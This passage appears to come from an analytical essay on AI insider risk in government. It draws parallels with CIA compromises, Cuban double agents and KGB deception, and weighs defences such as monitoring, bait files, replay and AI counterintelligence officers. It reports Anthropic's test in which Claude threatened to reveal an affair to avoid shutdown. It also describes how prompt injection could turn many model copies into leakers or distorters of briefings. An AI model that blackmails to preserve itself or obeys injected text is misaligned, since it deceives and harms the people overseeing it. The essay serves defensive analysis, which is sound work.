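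Researchers have since confirmed that the websites were easy to connect. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) reports that its team started with one site and found 885, in at least 29 languages. The sites shared pieces of code, and some had consecutive internet addresses. The CIA had bought the hosting in bulk, according to The Brush Pass' *On Agent Compromise in the Field*.

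This is strong evidence that one captured spy's website could lead to the others, but it doesn't establish how many people died as a result. Asharq Al-Awsat's *How Iranian Informants Were Failed by the CIA* reports that Reuters interviewed six Iranian former informants, and only one said the CIA had given him the vulnerable system. The system may have exposed at least 20 other spies in Iran, but some of the CIA's sources there must have been caught in other ways.

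Compartments can work at least as well for copies of a model as for people, since copies don't pick up secrets in casual conversation with colleagues. The danger again comes from whatever the compartments share. In Zenity's test on Amazon's platform, one agent's login could be used to reach all the others, much as the CIA's temporary system could be used to reach the main one.

Training can break compartments too. Pistillo and colleagues mention reports that a developer has used US Defense Department data to fine-tune a model, or train it further for particular work. If a ministry fine-tuned one model on secret files from several departments, every copy's weights would contain traces of each department's files. A model doesn't retain everything in its training data, but restricting which files a copy can open would no longer be enough to keep the departments' secrets apart.

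### Corroboration and Cuba's double agents

Intelligence analysts trust a report more if a second source confirms it. Suppose a service has five sources in a country, and each has a 20% chance of secretly working for the other side. If the chances are independent, all five are double agents only about once in 3,000 cases. If one enemy service controls either all five or none, the chance that all five are double agents is 20%, and their agreement adds very little confidence in the report.

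In 1987 a Cuban intelligence officer, Florentino Aspillaga, defected and revealed that many of the CIA's Cuban spies worked for Fidel Castro. In *Castro's Secrets*, a review of a book by the former US intelligence officer Brian Latell, Coffey (2012) says that Cuba had discovered and turned more than four dozen of them. Cuba had also sent people already loyal to Castro to volunteer as CIA spies. It then presented its double agents in public, and ten of them displayed CIA radios hidden in a briefcase, a picnic basket and toolboxes, along with hollow rocks for delivering money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim*.

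The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports similar numbers from Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA. It spreads the Cuban cases over 40 years, which can't be right, because the deception was revealed in 1987, when Castro had been in power for only 28 years. Fischer says that every CIA recruit in East Germany was a double agent. Fischer had sued the agency, so he had reason to be harsh, and the East German spymaster who made the same claim had reason to boast. But Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also said that double agents in Cuba and East Germany had duped the agency.

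Cuba's success is the closest human parallel to turning a whole fleet of AI copies, but it was much slower. Cuba gained four dozen double agents in 28 years, fewer than two a year, and its officers had to manage each one. The officers also had some advantages that an outsider attacking a ministry lacks. The spies lived in a country Castro controlled, and 95% of Cuba's own agents worked without pay, according to a defector whom Latell interviewed.

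An enemy can also manufacture corroboration for a single source. Orleans describes such a case in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*. In May 1987 a KGB officer named Aleksandr Zhomov offered to spy for the CIA and soon warned that the KGB was about to send it a series of false volunteers. They appeared over the next few months, which made Zhomov look genuine. But the KGB had sent him too, to draw attention away from Ames.

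The KGB had an unusual advantage, because Ames knew how the CIA judged its sources. Many CIA officers believed the KGB would never risk using one of its own staff officers as bait, and Orleans thinks Ames probably passed this on. A foreign service that practises on the public version of a ministry's AI model has a similar advantage, because it can find out beforehand what the checking copy will accept.

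Copies make false corroboration even easier because the attacker doesn't have to coordinate them. If copies in two departments read the same altered page, they may put the same false statement into two briefings, and a minister who sees both may take the second as confirmation. Analysts therefore need to know which documents and which model each briefing came from. Two copies that used different documents give some independent support, but much less if they had to interpret the evidence, because they tend to misread it in the same way.

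Using models from several companies helps less than it might seem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against judging diversity by counting suppliers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures exaggerate the problem, because measuring errors against the same outcomes can itself make them correlate. For example, two forecasters who always gave a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

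### Whether punishment deters

An official who considers spying has to weigh the risk of prison, and in some countries execution, but an injected copy does not. Martin and Mercer add that nobody has settled whether an AI system can be held accountable, or who should be accountable in its place.

Threatening a model could backfire. In a 2025 experiment that Graves describes, Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. Claude learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the 16 models that Anthropic tested in similar situations showed some tendency to blackmail. Anthropic had designed the scenario to tempt them, and it later reported a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the threat of shutdown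 makes a model behave better.

Deterrence has to work on the people behind the attack instead. Martin and Mercer recommend persuading hostile states that any attempt to manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public. This may be harder than deterring human espionage. When China dismantled the CIA's network, the agency lost people it had promised to protect. A service that loses 50 turned copies loses no lives and perhaps no staff, but it does lose the attack text and the work that went into it.

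### Three proposals for dealing with AI insiders

Pistillo and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. They argue that a model with authorised access can leak, steal or sabotage just as an employee can, and that existing rules often cover only "a person". They want the US government to test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously, and define which behaviour should lead to a model losing its access.

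They are right about the kinds of harm, and closing a gap in the rules makes sense however many copies there are. But the memo is mainly about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and it doesn't cover an outsider who subverts many copies at once. The number of copies matters for misalignment too, since a bad goal in the weights would be present in all of them. If a rule removed access from only the one copy that misbehaved, the other 4,999 would still have both access and the same goal. The rule should apply to every copy of the model, at least until investigators know whether the cause lay in the weights or in something that one copy had read.

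Martin and Mercer adapt the methods of personnel security, which they divide into checks before granting access, monitoring afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. To stop models from drifting from their goals, they also suggest using models from different suppliers to check each other's work, as colleagues might notice someone behaving oddly. Of the three proposals, this comes closest to a defence against losing a whole fleet, because it doesn't depend on one set of weights. However, they don't discuss how far different suppliers' models fail together, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests that this is a serious limit.

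Graves wants intelligence agencies to employ AI counterintelligence officers. They would work for the agency rather than the supplier, and would need a security clearance and enough technical knowledge to understand model audits. They would track which files each AI agent had used and which reports it had helped write, and would recheck models regularly, as agencies do with cleared staff. Graves's main worry is that a model might quietly distort analysis by choosing which reports an analyst sees. She compares this to Kim Philby's position when he ran British counterintelligence against the Soviet Union.

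Graves doesn't work through an attack on many copies either, but her list of files and reports would give an officer most of what they needed to investigate one. She classes a model exposed through a software vulnerability as a cybersecurity problem, and many organisations would put prompt injection in that category. A ministry's cybersecurity staff could then remove the malicious text without anyone being responsible for checking which briefings it had affected. The cybersecurity and counterintelligence teams would have to investigate together.

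### What copying gives the defender

Copying also helps the ministry, first of all with testing. A security officer who tests one official learns little about the next, and the official will soon tire of it. Martin and Mercer note that models don't tire of tests and that automated tests run very quickly. If 3,000 attacks of one kind all failed on a single copy, the arithmetic FAR.AI used for the models it couldn't break would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand such attacks would work on any copy with the same set-up.

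The result doesn't cover copies with other instructions or tools, or an attacker who invents a new method. It also may not predict how copies behave together. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task but the smallest, three percentage points, when Srinivasan and colleagues asked for a program to recommend news articles. A model may also behave better when it detects a test than it would in real use.

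Investigators can replay what a copy did. If a copy has forwarded a confidential file and they suspect a paragraph in an email, they can give fresh copies the same material 20 times with the paragraph and 20 times without it. If the fresh copies forward the file 12 times with the paragraph and never without it, the investigators have found the cause. They can't test a human official this way, because they can't rerun his life without his first meeting with a case officer.

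A useful replay requires the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn, and a record of everything the copy read, including web pages that may have changed since. These records would be a valuable target themselves, because they bring together files that the ministry had kept in separate compartments.

Bait is also much easier to use with copies. To make Zhomov convincing, the KGB had to risk a staff officer who might really defect, and its officers feared being punished later for releasing true information. A ministry can put a fake file in front of every copy with very little effort and raise an alarm if any copy tries to send it out. Ghanem suggests planting harmless injections to test whether the different models in a system follow them.

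The bait has to vary, however, because an attacker who recognises one fake file can avoid all the others in the same format, just as Citizen Lab needed only one of the CIA's websites to find hundreds more. Bait also catches only copies that look for secrets, so it would not reveal a copy instructed to leave a warning out of a briefing.

Graves points out that models can be "paused, copied, and interrogated" in ways that people can't. This could solve an old problem in counterintelligence. Security officers who discover a spy may want to leave him in place to learn what the other side is after, but he keeps doing damage while he is there. The CIA accepted Zhomov partly because, if he was false, his reports would show what the KGB wanted it to believe. If a copy has been turned, the ministry can cut off its real access and run a duplicate in an imitation office full of invented files. The attacker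 may realise what has happened when the real information stops, but by then investigators may have seen what the copy was looking for.

Finally, a ministry administrator can disable every copy of a model with one change. Finding and suspending 50 human spies could take weeks, and the first arrest would warn the others.

### The cost of suspending a fleet and assessing the damage

The ministry can easily switch off a fleet, but it may not be able to manage without it. If 5,000 copies each do a quarter of one official's work, suspending them removes the work of 1,250 officials at once. The US military, where about half a million people use generative AI almost every day, would face much greater disruption. Managers will be tempted to wait for firm evidence while the attack continues.

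An enemy could exploit this by planting an obvious attack just to make the ministry shut down its own systems. The KGB's false volunteers had a similar effect. They took up most of the time and staff of the CIA's Moscow station, which knew they were false but kept dealing with them to protect Zhomov.

A ministry can limit the disruption by preparing smaller steps. It might first block all copies from sending anything outside the building, which would prevent most theft while letting them continue to draft documents. If it had a second supplier's model ready, it could move the most urgent work there, but it would need to keep the new model from reading the same malicious text. Neither step would stop copies from distorting briefings, so the ministry would still need people who could do the work by hand.

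After stopping the attack, the ministry has to find out what it lost. Part of this is easier with AI copies than with a human spy, because a complete log lists every file a copy opened and every message it sent. In the Ames case, investigators depended largely on what he chose to admit and what they could reconstruct.

The difficulty is the amount of material. The CIA admitted in 1995 that over eight years it had issued 35 reports based on double agents and 60 based on suspected ones, according to the Washington Free Beacon. If 200 turned copies each produced 20 documents a day for a month, the ministry would have 120,000 to check. At five minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Another AI model could do much of the sorting, but that model would also read the attack text, so the ministry would have to be confident that the same attack didn't work on it.

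Some of the damage will have spread beyond the documents. Graves points out that patching a model doesn't let the supplier recall an intelligence estimate or reopen a judgement that an agency has already shared with an ally. Officials may have quoted a distorted briefing in their own papers, and other copies of the model may have summarised those papers. The ministry could trace this spread only if it had recorded which documents drew on which others before it had any reason to suspect an attack.
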